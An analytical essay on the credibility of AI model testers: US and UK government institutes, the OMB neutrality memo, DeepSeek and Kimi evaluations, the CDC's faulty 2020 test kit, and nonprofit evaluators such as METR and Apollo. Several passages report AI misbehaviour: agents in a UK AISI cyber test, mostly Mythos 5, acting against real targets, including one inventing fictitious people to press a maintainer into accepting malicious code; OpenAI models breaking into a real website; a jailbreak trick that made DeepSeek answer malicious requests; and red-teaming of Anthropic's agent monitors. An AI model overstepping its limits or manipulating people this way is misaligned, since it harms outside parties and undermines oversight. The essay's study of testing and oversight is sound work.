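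Trump's executive order against "woke" AI covers only federal purchases, and he wrote in it that the government should hesitate to regulate models in the private market. But the government is the technology industry's biggest buyer, as Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) pointed out, so a rule about purchases also pressures companies over content.

The order responded to a real problem. Trump cited an image model that changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings. In *The political preferences of LLMs*, Rozado (2024) gave 11 political orientation tests to 24 chatbots, and most scored left of centre on most of the tests. Defining a neutral score is harder. In *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026) had 19 models describe 3,991 political figures and compared how favourable the descriptions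 were. The models differed by region, and the American ones also differed among themselves over progressive values. Researchers can measure how far apart two models are without deciding which is neutral, but an official who enforces neutrality has to make that decision.

Suppose a federal employee asks a model why some groups of applicants get fewer job interviews, and the model cites research on unconscious bias. Officials might disagree about whether the answer is a truthful summary of the evidence or the dogma that the president named, and the agency's view is the one that affects the contract.

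The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) put the order into practice in December 2025 with memo M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*. The memo is milder than the order and restates the neutrality principle without the words "such as DEI". Agencies must ask sellers for ordinary documents, such as an acceptable use policy and the developer's published description of the model, and for a way to report biased answers. Agencies can also request the seller's own bias tests, which might compare answers to paired prompts on political topics. They should make compliance a condition of payment, so that they can cancel the contract if the seller refuses to fix a violation. Under Trump's order, the seller must then also pay to remove the model.

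Companies run these tests and officials read the results, so this is not state testing. OMB also excluded general testing standards from the memo, which expires after two years unless OMB extends it. M-26-04 therefore does not require CAISI to score models for wokeness. But NIST lists an agreement under which CAISI supports evaluation for federal procurement, so CAISI would be an obvious agency for a future administration to ask for an official neutrality score.

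The order is also awkward for people who think that officials accountable to voters should make value judgments about AI. Trump won an election, his order is public, and a successor can revoke it. If the order still politicizes testing, those people need some way to tell a democratic choice of criteria from a political abuse of them.

One reasonable test is whether officials chose the criterion openly, before they knew the results, and apply it to every model in the same way. The order does fairly well on this test, since it is public and covers every seller. It does badly in naming only one side's dogma. Companies learn from it that they could lose a contract over a left-wing answer, but learn much less about the risk of a right-wing one. OMB's guidance omits the example, which helps a little, but the order remains in force and companies can read both.

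### What CAISI reported about DeepSeek

CAISI's reports on Chinese models are better evidence about state testing, because its own staff ran the tests. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed the centre to evaluate leading Chinese models. In September, CAISI compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, on 19 benchmarks. The best American model solved over 20% more of the software and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model. When testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of plainly malicious requests, against 8% for the American models. CAISI also reported on price and on how fast DeepSeek was gaining users. It found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party (CCP) narratives as the American models did.

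Howard Lutnick, who headed CAISI's parent department as Commerce Secretary, announced that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI's staff had been more careful. According to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, they wrote that including a model did not imply that it was better than another "on any specific task or in general", and that their measurements had known limitations. Axios reported in *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* that Representative Darin LaHood, an Illinois Republican, hoped the report would win more support from both parties for a bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices.

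The angriest criticism came from Hartford, a developer of open models, who called CAISI's report a "political hit piece" in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*. He objected that some of the benchmarks were private, so nobody else could check them, and that CAISI had tested for Chinese bias but not for American bias. He also accused the report of conflating the risks of using DeepSeek's app, which sends users' data to China, with those of downloading the model and running it on your own computer, which doesn't.

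Hartford got some things wrong, including his claim that CAISI had compared DeepSeek with no other open models. One of the four American models in the comparison, OpenAI's gpt-oss, is open. He also makes uncensored models himself, so he has a stake in how governments treat weak safeguards. His complaint about bias is stronger. CAISI did ask American models the same questions about China, but because the test was built from CCP narratives, it cannot detect a model that repeats US government narratives.

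The underlying figures are also less alarming than the headline. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that, in one set of questions, DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with misleading CCP claims in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, while the American models did so in 2% to 3%. An American using DeepSeek in English would therefore encounter such claims about twice as often as with an American model, rather than four times as often.

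American models are not a neutral baseline either. *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a study in *Nature* that put the same political questions to American models in Chinese and in English. Claude Opus's Chinese answer was more favourable to China's leaders and institutions than its English one 88% of the time, and GPT-4o's was 84% of the time. The researchers attribute this kind of slant to state media in the training data, and they found no sign that Beijing had deliberately manipulated the companies. University researchers can therefore test for political content too, and these researchers tested American models, which CAISI had less reason to do.

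CAISI continued this line of testing in December 2025, when it gave Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, a "CCP alignment score". The model agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese and 7% in English. By August 2026 Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House Select Committee on the CCP, had written to Lutnick to complain that such results had stopped appearing and to ask whether they would resume. The letter also raised White House interference in the centre (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). CAISI may have had technical reasons to leave the results out, but outsiders cannot distinguish those from political ones, and they cannot use replication to check results that were never published.

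### Is the eight-month gap real?

CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, published on 1 May 2026, was more careful. CAISI (2026) concluded that the model was the most capable Chinese model it had tested and lagged about eight months behind the American frontier. DeepSeek's own results had put it level with models only two months old.

The two testers disagreed largely because they chose different tests. These are some of CAISI's scores, as the percentage of tasks solved:

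| Benchmark | Subject | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96 | 95 | 96 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science | 90 | 91 | 96 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software | 74 | 79 | 81 |
| PortBench | Software | 44 | 60 | 78 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract reasoning | 46 | 63 | 79 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cyber | 32 | 46 | 71 |

CAISI borrowed a method from school examinations to turn such scores into a lag in months. The method gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model succeeds with probability σ(θ − δ), where σ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1. If ability equals difficulty, the model succeeds half the time. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, then looks up when American models reached DeepSeek's level.

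The measured lag depends on how much each subject counts. CAISI gave its five subjects equal weight, so the three mathematics tests together counted as much as the single cyber test. DeepSeek did almost as well as any other model in mathematics but scored less than half of what GPT-5.5 did on the cyber test. Equal weights are a sensible default, but a tester who cared mainly about cyberattacks would report a longer lag, and one who cared mainly about mathematics would report hardly any.

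CAISI took several steps that make deliberate slanting less likely. It committed to its set of benchmarks in advance and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it was running the model properly. It also reported that DeepSeek V4 cost less than the most comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, which did not fit the message Lutnick had promoted the year before. Outsiders still can't fully check the result. DeepSeek trailed badly on PortBench, which is CAISI's own secret test, and on ARC-AGI-2, whose questions are only partly open to outsiders. Secrecy keeps companies from training their models on the questions. An independent body that held the questions and reran the tests would keep that benefit and remove much of the suspicion.

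Nongovernmental estimates of the gap are close to CAISI's eight months. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to about the end of 2025, with a range of four to 14. DeepSeek itself conceded a lag of three to six months, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. CAISI's figure is higher than Epoch AI's average and DeepSeek's own estimate, but it is well within Epoch AI's range, and critics who dismiss it as propaganda have to explain why Epoch AI's average is so close.

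The trend is more open to dispute. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* noted that CAISI's chart shows a widening gap, while an index from the private firm Artificial Analysis shows a roughly constant one. Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 465* that Britain's AISI had found that the gap in cyber ability between open models and the best closed ones shrank in 2026. That is a different comparison, but its open models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, were both Chinese. So within a few months a minister could have found respectable support for saying that China was falling behind, keeping pace or catching up.

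### The joint test of Kimi K3

A second government can make this kind of selection harder. On 23 July 2026, a week after Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, the British and American institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*. They used ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University with 41 real vulnerabilities in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Kimi K3 scored 32%, ahead of GLM-5.2 at 24%. But it never managed to run its own code on the target, the most serious outcome, which the strongest models achieved on an average of 20 of the 41 vulnerabilities.

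UK AISI and CAISI also tested Kimi K3 on a 32-step attack against a simulated company network. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models, and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. Its safeguards did not block the attempts. The institutes called the results preliminary. They noted that the simulated network had no defenders and that Kimi K3's overall cyber score was less certain because it rested on one benchmark.

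The two institutes' joint evaluation answers several of the critics' points. Neither government wrote ExploitBench, and its tasks are public, so anyone can rerun it. British staff had no obvious reason to flatter Lutnick. If either institute had exaggerated, the other would have had to put its name to the exaggeration.

But Britain and the United States are close allies, and Britain has courted the same American companies. A joint test is more likely to catch one partner's mistakes than to reveal a bias that comes from an interest they share. It also doesn't stop politicians from using the results selectively. Khanna's letter to Lutnick quoted the finding about weak safeguards but left out the finding that Kimi K3 was well behind the American models.

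### Tests for people in other countries

Most people who use an AI model live outside the country that tested it. *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026), a comment from the British foreign policy institute Chatham House, describes the US and China as rivals arguing over whose models everyone else should use. Xi Jinping had just promised cooperation in Africa, Latin America and Southeast Asia through a new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Governments in those regions may soon have American and Chinese findings about each other's models, but their citizens can't vote in either country.

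A government can reasonably use another country's measurements of an AI model. Whether Kimi K3 can break into a browser doesn't depend on who runs the test, and a result that others can reproduce is valid in any country. A government has less reason to accept another country's judgment about how much risk is acceptable. American officials may decide that a model's cyber ability is tolerable because American companies have strong defences, but a country with older software and fewer security staff could sensibly disagree. If people exposed to a risk are owed a say in it, American officials have no right to decide for other countries.

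Some countries' speech rules already affect what AI models will write for people in other countries, who never consented to those rules. Osmonbekov also reports a study by Meta's Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews the company's decisions about content. Its researchers, working from Australia, asked ten commercial models for political criticism of leaders in ten countries. The models refused 34% of requests about countries with restrictive speech laws and 14% of requests about freer ones. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick refused to make a protest flyer about Xi, and one of its responses included a warning that such criticism could be "sensitive or illegal" in China. Two models, from Google and xAI, refused none of the requests, so developers can avoid the problem. If companies sell one version of a model worldwide, an American rule on ideological neutrality could affect users abroad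 in the same way. OMB lets agencies ask sellers whether they changed a model to satisfy a foreign government, and a buyer in Brazil might want to ask whether they changed it to satisfy the US government.

Governments are trying to agree on testing methods. AISI reported that an international network on AI measurement met in Seoul in July 2026 to work on best practice. Common methods help members check one another's results, but they don't settle who chooses the models to test or how much risk is too much. Countries with no part in those choices may distrust the results, as some did with the UN climate panel's early work. A finding that American and Chinese institutes both signed would probably persuade more of the world than one from two allies.

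For now, outsiders can check Chinese models more easily than American ones. Moonshot planned to release Kimi K3's weights, the numbers that make up the model, by 27 July, which would let any government with enough computers repeat the British and American tests. The American models in the same comparison are closed, and the institutes tested them with safeguards switched off, so a government would need the developers' permission to repeat those tests.

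## The case that governments lack the competence to be believed

A government testing institute can get its results wrong even if ministers never interfere with it, and some critics think this is reason enough to keep governments out of testing. People who trust an official test are slow to look for its mistakes, and when a mistake becomes public, they may also ignore the institute's next warning, even if it is correct.

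A wrong test result does more damage when more people act on it. Suppose 100 hospitals are considering a dangerous model. The developer's own test catches such models 80% of the time, and 30 hospitals rely on it. On average, 24 hospitals heed a warning and six are falsely reassured. Now suppose a government test catches 90% of dangerous models and 90 hospitals rely on it. On average, 81 heed a warning and nine are falsely reassured, more than before even though the test is better. The government test is still well worth having. But if it caught only half of dangerous models, it would mislead 45 hospitals on average, as many as it warned. Accuracy therefore matters more when a tester is widely believed, and critics worry that people will believe a government tester because it is official, whether or not it is competent.

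A model that an institute wrongly clears may do visible harm, but if the institute wrongly calls a model dangerous and the developer shelves it, probably nobody will find out. Most of an institute's known mistakes will therefore be dangers it missed, which gives its staff a reason to err towards alarm.

### The CDC's faulty coronavirus test

In January 2020 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), then among the most respected health agencies in the world, began designing a test for the new coronavirus. The kit's three components, N1, N2 and N3, each contained short pieces of DNA meant to glow if a particular stretch of the virus's genetic material was present. If only one or two components glowed, the result was inconclusive. The laboratory then had to repeat the test and, if the result was the same, contact the CDC about sending the sample there.

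The CDC began shipping kits to state public health laboratories on 5 February. Within days, several laboratories reported that N1 and N3 were glowing when no virus was present. *Analysis of the initial lot of the CDC 2019-Novel Coronavirus* (Lee, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) describes the two unrelated faults that CDC scientists eventually found. N1 was contaminated with synthetic viral DNA that the CDC had made at about the same time, which the scientists recognised because it differed from the real virus at four points. N3 was badly designed, since two of its pieces could stick to each other and glow without any virus. In the scientists' experiments, N3 from the original kits glowed in 97% of samples that contained only water. The rate may have been lower in February 2020, because the scientists also found that older kits gave more false signals.

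*CDC's Internal Control Weaknesses Led to Its Initial COVID-19 Test Kit Failure* (2023), from the US health department's Office of Inspector General, describes more ordinary management failures. The CDC had assigned the test kit to a research laboratory with two or three scientists, a yearly budget of $200,000 to $300,000 and no written procedures for making test kits. Its lead scientist asked for about 20 more people and got about 13, some of them part-time. Under pressure to hurry, a second CDC laboratory made the viral material and the kit's ingredients at the same time, which it normally avoided because one could contaminate the other.

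The CDC then shipped kits before it had finished checking their quality. Officials released the kit even though a final check on 6 February suggested that it could fail 33% of the time, according to NPR's *CDC Report* (2020), which drew on a leaked internal review.

Federal rules made the mistake hard to work around. The CDC could not distribute a kit without emergency authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration, and it needed an updated authorisation for the corrected version. Each state laboratory had to verify the kit before using it on patients. The HHS Office of Inspector General notes that until a state laboratory succeeded in doing so, the CDC's own laboratory was the only one in the country able to test patients for the virus. The problem lasted for weeks, until states were allowed to run their own tests.

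Kelly Wroblewski of the Association of Public Health Laboratories said three weeks passed between the CDC's first kit and a working replacement. In BuzzFeed News' *The CDC Blames Contamination And Design Flaws*, she said it had felt like "driving blind", but that the failure certainly did not cause the initial spread of the virus in the United States. The corrected kit came out in late February, and American laboratories used the CDC's kits for more than a year.

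This case supports the critics in one important way. Thousands of people had built the CDC's reputation over decades, so the state laboratories could infer almost nothing from it about the handful of scientists who made this kit. An AI testing institute can have the same problem, because a government that excels at cryptography or tracking epidemics may still give a new kind of test to a small team with no procedures for it.

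But the state laboratories caught the error within days, because they had to check the kit before relying on it. Most of the harm came from having no other permitted test in the meantime. Government testers of AI have no such monopoly today, since developers and private firms run their own tests. A law that required official clearance before a model could go on the market would come closer to recreating the conditions of February 2020. AI testing also has few equivalents of the state laboratories. When a government uses secret questions on a closed model, hardly anyone can repeat the test, and a result that wrongly clears the model gives no visible sign of error like the glow from the faulty kit.

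### What the failure did to trust

The HHS Office of Inspector General warned that weak controls could damage public trust in the CDC and so make its work harder. The concern is reasonable, but the warning doesn't measure either effect.

Opinion surveys have trouble measuring the damage too, because so much else happened soon after. The CDC had a working kit by the end of February 2020, before the pandemic had disrupted most Americans' lives. Fights over masks, political interference, school closures and vaccines came later, and polls from that summer onward reflect those as well. To isolate the effect of the faulty kit, pollsters would have needed to ask the same question just before February and again within a few weeks. Even then, many people would have been reacting to the general shortage of tests, for which the CDC was only partly responsible. A large fall in trust over the whole pandemic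 is therefore weak evidence that one botched test can ruin an agency's credibility.

The CDC's slowness to explain itself may also have mattered. It finished an internal analysis in March 2020 but kept it private, and the scientists did not publish their account until December 2021, 22 months after the first kits failed. People still disagree about who was at fault. Lee and colleagues concluded that N1 became contaminated in a research laboratory that was checking its quality. An investigation by BuzzFeed News suggested that a larger CDC laboratory may have been at fault instead. The Inspector General said only that nobody could rule out contamination.

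### America's underfunded testers

The critics' best evidence about AI is CAISI, the US centre that tests AI models. It gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story. It has also lost staff, has no permanent director and has stopped publishing its research. OpenAI, whose models it tests, has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

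Work done on a small budget can still be good. CAISI's estimate of how far China lags in AI, for example, was close to those of private researchers. The budget matters more because it limits how much the centre can test and how quickly it can replace tests that models have outgrown. Skilled people's time is the scarce resource, and $10 million does not buy much of it. AISI took five months to build its latest simulated network for cyber tests, while a typical successful attempt on it used only a few hundred dollars' worth of AI.

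Other American agencies have a role too. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that lets developers submit models for up to 30 days of classified cybersecurity testing before release. The order made the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA), and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects critical infrastructure, jointly responsible for setting up the process. By then the administration had cut CISA's staff by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials, according to *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) from the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute that is highly critical of the administration. The institute also thinks the Treasury lacks the expertise to lead. The NSA has largely escaped deep cuts, so the government still has skilled people, but the order did not specify how the government would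 staff the testing.

A thirty-day deadline is also short. A tester that followed the AI Security Institute's early plan, running quick tests first and slower studies only after worrying results, could easily miss it. More automation has probably shortened some stages since then.

Because the process is classified, outsiders cannot tell whether the testers are competent. A commentary in Semafor argued in August 2026 that secrecy does not inspire confidence, and that nobody approves medicines or tests cars this way. It said the government probably had little to hide yet, since private companies know far more about AI safety. On this view, the real purpose of the tests is to give officials early notice of what new models can do. If so, public belief hardly matters. A secret test can help the NSA prepare for an attack, but it cannot also reassure the public.

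### What AISI has published about its own mistakes

Defenders of state testing can point to Britain, whose AISI has published enough for outsiders to judge its competence. It has made Inspect, the software it uses to run evaluations, available to anyone. It has also explained technical precautions, such as scoring a model on different tasks from those it used to practise getting the best performance out of the model.

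On 1 December 2026 AISI published its results on Zero Energy, the simulated company network that took five months to build. Unlike earlier networks of this kind, it contained no deliberate weakness for models to find. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Two OpenAI models still broke in, and AISI's chief executive said the institute had expected the test "to hold for a lot longer". AISI published a full technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), alongside its summary.

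AISI also disclosed that a setup error had given the models extra access at the start, as Constantin (2026) noted in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The error made the test easier than AISI intended, so the models may look somewhat more capable than they are. Readers can allow for that because AISI disclosed the error. A specialist firm and a government review both missed it, which suggests that these tests are hard to build correctly.

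AISI had made a much more serious mistake that summer. From 25 to 28 July 2026, during a cyber test, AI agents acted against real people and organisations on the open internet. AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, counts 19 such actions in 10 of the test's 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real harm.

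AISI accepted much of the blame. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards, which was common practice, but it had not reconsidered the danger as models improved. In some runs it had set up the instructions wrongly, making the task appear impossible within the agent's limits. Nobody was monitoring the agents as they worked, and AISI's security team noticed the problem only when data began leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. AISI then stopped every run within an hour and promised tighter controls.

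In October it published a follow-up, AISI (2026), on why Mythos 5 had behaved as it did. AISI wrote there that a test environment has to prevent harm however the model behaves, so it did not use the model's conduct as an excuse, even if a suspicious reader might see the follow-up as shifting attention from the institute to the model.

### Whether admitting errors raises trust

An admission of error is evidence of both honesty and imperfect competence, so its effect on trust should depend on what people doubted beforehand. People who suspected AISI of hiding bad news have a reason to trust it more after August, while those who had assumed that government scientists knew what they were doing have a reason to trust it less.

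Disclosure is also better evidence of honesty when the mistake would otherwise have stayed hidden. The agents in July left fake accounts and malicious code on GitHub, a public website where programmers share their work, and a volunteer had already caught one of them, so the story might well have come out anyway. Few people outside AISI could have discovered the December error, in which the models started with too much access, so admitting it may be better evidence of candour even though the error was less dramatic.

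Neither case shows whether admitting the error raised or lowered trust, since nobody can observe how the same public would have reacted to silence. A randomised experiment could come closer. Researchers would give some people a test report that admits an error and others the same report without the admission, then ask both groups whether they believe a later finding. A third group should learn of the error from a journalist, because when a government doesn't admit a mistake, someone else often reveals it.

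Even a clear result would not settle what an institute should do. If a tester has been careless, people who trust it less after reading its report are judging it correctly and placing their trust intelligently, as O'Neill recommends. An institute would become less trustworthy if it hid its errors to gain trust because polls showed that candour was unpopular.

### Competent compared with whom?

Private testers made mistakes very similar to AISI's in the summer of 2026, which weakens the case against government testers unless critics compare them with an ideal laboratory. On 29 July, the day after AISI discovered its incident, a misconfiguration at Irregular, a private security firm, let OpenAI's models reach the internet during a test. The models broke into a real website, which they treated as part of the exercise, according to CyberScoop's *AISI, OpenAI report more 'unsanctioned' model hacks*.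 OpenAI and Anthropic had already reported similar incidents of their own. A well-funded state institute, a specialist firm and two leading developers had all underestimated what the models would do.

They made the same kind of mistake partly because they use the same methods, and the science behind those methods is still immature. Even in August 2026, Semafor's commentary said there was little prospect of certifying any model as safe. The science available to nonprofits and universities is no more mature. A government that called a model safe would be claiming more than anyone can show, and so would a contractor. A state tester can avoid part of the problem by reporting what it tried and what happened, without calling the model safe.

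The comparison also varies by country. Britain's institute can plausibly claim to match the private testers, but a depleted CISA probably cannot. A government in that position might do better to pay for outside tests until it has rebuilt its staff.

Nobody can yet rank these testers by how often they fail, because the public knows only about disclosed failures. AISI published an account of its July incident within a week and planned an outside review by METR. The public learned of Irregular's incident from its client, OpenAI, while Irregular was still investigating. Counting known errors would penalise the testers that report them, so a fair comparison would require every tester, public or private, to disclose its failures under the same rules.

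## The case for nonprofit and academic evaluators

Supporters of nonprofit and university testers argue that credibility comes from expertise, openness and independence from both commercial interests and government. A research group that takes no money from AI companies gains nothing when a model sells, and no minister can order it to soften a report. Supporters therefore think a small group of specialists with these qualities deserves more trust than a ministry trying to attract AI investment.

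The argument depends on how particular groups work, because registering as a charity does not give a group these qualities. A nonprofit that signs a strict confidentiality agreement may be less open than a government institute that publishes its own mistakes, and a professor who advises a developer has closer ties to its profits than a civil servant does. METR, which has worked inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, is the best-documented group.

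Two exercises give evidence of METR's skill. In March 2026 one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several new weaknesses. In October a METR employee and one from another nonprofit, Redwood Research, did the same at OpenAI. The METR *Updates* page lists both exercises and reports that METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. That is seven times what CAISI gets in a year, though donors may pay it over several years.

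### METR inside Anthropic

Openness has been harder to achieve. METR's first trials with GPT-4 and Claude took place under confidentiality agreements, and it had no right to tell outsiders what it found. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI later gave METR more rights for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, including access to their most capable internal models and the models' raw reasoning. The companies decided which confidential details METR could publish, but it told readers where a deletion mattered to its conclusions.

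In May 2026 METR (2026) published a review of the part of Anthropic's February risk report that dealt with the danger of models automating AI research. METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. It also published an updated review covering changes it expected Anthropic to make.

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. They work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) likens them to the examiners that regulators station inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions.

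METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published three weeks later, examined how much faster Anthropic was improving its models than before, and how much of the speedup came from AI helping with the research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks on the work. They held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and use of AI.

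The main measurement used an index that combines many benchmark scores into one scale. Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4. METR settled on an estimate of about 2, said it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3, and guessed that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the speed-up.

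METR also read both the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. The public version said that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher (Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026). METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was consistent with that number, but METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, and also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

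Only someone who had read both versions could have noticed the understatement, and METR pointed it out in public while its staff had desks at the company. That disclosure is the best evidence for the nonprofit model. The headline finding of rapid acceleration is weaker evidence of independence, because it supported the warning that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had been giving since September that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI.

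But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose the redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it. Other experts might have read that evidence differently, but they cannot see it. Although METR saw far more than any academic outside the company could have, it could show readers much less than academics ordinarily show in a paper.

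### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI followed on 16 November. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four outside groups. Apollo Research is examining whether models try to work covertly against their developers. METR is looking for misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for success. Transluce is assessing the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire is studying what happens inside the models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers. METR and Transluce are nonprofits, but Goodfire is a company, and Apollo Research markets monitoring software.

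Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms of the agreement. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but may not ask it to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls this right to explain the limits of Apollo's work an essential part of the agreement.

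*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of Transluce's six-week pilot. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends, decides whether to grant requests for more access, and can request redactions. Transluce will publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI declined. It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI keeps for internal use, so if the worst behaviour appears only in one of those models, the public will not learn of it from Transluce. An oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings.

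OpenAI can also ask the assessors to delay publication. A delay is reasonable when a report describes a weakness that attackers could exploit before OpenAI fixes it, but it could also keep an unfavorable finding from the public until after a launch.

Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but thinks they fall short of the employee-like access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September. Transluce describes its own access as "not comparable" to an employee's. Mowshowitz also thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work. He cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. This could reassure readers about Goodfire's motives or remind them how close the two companies are.

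### Access, money and people

A developer that lets evaluators in can usually also send them away. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), a blunt critique published before the October arrangement, argues that METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic could not revoke. The comparison with bank examiners fails here because a bank cannot expel its examiners for writing a harsh report. Anthropic would get bad publicity if it expelled METR, especially after publicly committing to outside evaluation, but it could limit the damage by inviting a more lenient evaluator instead.

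State testers also depend on voluntary access. Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to Britain's AISI in September 2026 (Ruberry, 2026, *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*). This is a reason to give testers a legal right of access, which a legislature could grant to a nonprofit as well as to its own institute.

METR is more independent of AI companies in its funding than in its access to their models. It takes no payment from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of the leading ones. But it uses the companies' models for free, through what it calls "significant free tokens", for research and engineering as well as evaluations. Free use creates less dependence than a fee because it doesn't pay anyone's salary, but if the companies withdrew it, METR would have to find the money or do less. OpenAI is also covering Transluce's computing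 costs. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, though Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better, according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026).

An evaluator barred from taking AI companies' money can still take money from their investors. When Anthropic announced its first large funding round in 2021, it named Jaan Tallinn as the lead investor and Eric Schmidt among the others. Tallinn is the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which has recommended grants that METR received, and Schmidt co-founded Schmidt Sciences, which also supports METR. These ties do not show that either man has influenced a finding. METR has dozens of other donors, and a philanthropist who worries about AI might want a harsh report even on a company he has invested in.

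METR is not fully independent of governments either. AISI is one of its donors, and the European Union's AI Office pays it for technical advice. AISI planned an outside review of its July incident, in which METR would be judging one of its own funders.

The closest ties are personal. Gyges quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside. But the field is small, and people who know how to test a frontier model have often worked for a company that builds one. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, previously worked at OpenAI. Excluding everyone with such ties would leave few competent testers, so OpenAI's protocol relies on disclosure of conflicts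 and cooling-off periods.

People leave governments for AI companies too. *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter from Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science committee, concerns Matt Clifford, who had advised the prime minister on AI and chaired ARIA, a public research agency. Clifford planned to stay on as chair while taking a senior role at Anthropic. Onwurah called this a clear conflict of interest and asked the minister for AI to explain by 18 September how the government had assessed it. Clifford's public office did not prevent the conflict, but it meant that Onwurah could question a minister about it.

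### The FrontierMath dispute

A dispute over Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI progress, shows how much damage an undisclosed tie can do even without proof of a false result. In November 2024 Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a set of several hundred very hard mathematics problems that it kept private so that companies could not train their models on them. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved about 25% of the problems. Earlier models had solved no more than 2%. Epoch AI revealed only around then, in a revised version of its paper, that OpenAI had supported the project.

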